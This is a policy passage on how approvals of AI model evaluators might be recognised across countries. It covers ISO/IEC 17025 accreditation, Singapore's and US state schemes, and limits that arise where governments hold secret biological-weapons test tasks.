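The same model is sold in dozens of countries, so developers and evaluators would save a lot of work if one country's approval counted in another. National accreditation bodies have a clear advantage in making that possible. If UKAS accredited an evaluator to ISO/IEC 17025, the global mutual recognition arrangement would already cover that accreditation, although each regulator would still decide whether to rely on it.

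None of the newer schemes has anything comparable. Singapore's programme asks firms to commit to doing business in Singapore, which is reasonable for a scheme that supports the local market but awkward for an evaluator based elsewhere. Its accreditation is also not automatically recognised abroad, even though it has the same name as the kind that is. In the United States, an evaluator might need separate approvals for California and Connecticut. The federal discussion draft would override some state laws on AI, but Congress may never pass it.

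Recognition between countries may not be possible for some tests. A government that has written secret tasks about biological weapons is unlikely to give them to a foreign assessor and may not trust a foreign evaluator's results on the subject. Close allies might make their own arrangements.

Legislators could, with little effort, make accreditations easier to recognize. California, for example, could accept accreditation from any signatory of the global arrangement as proof of an evaluator's technical competence, provided that the accreditation covered the relevant test. The state would then need to examine only the evaluator's independence. A new international arrangement for AI evaluators could take much longer. Laboratory accreditation bodies signed the global arrangement 23 years after their first conference.
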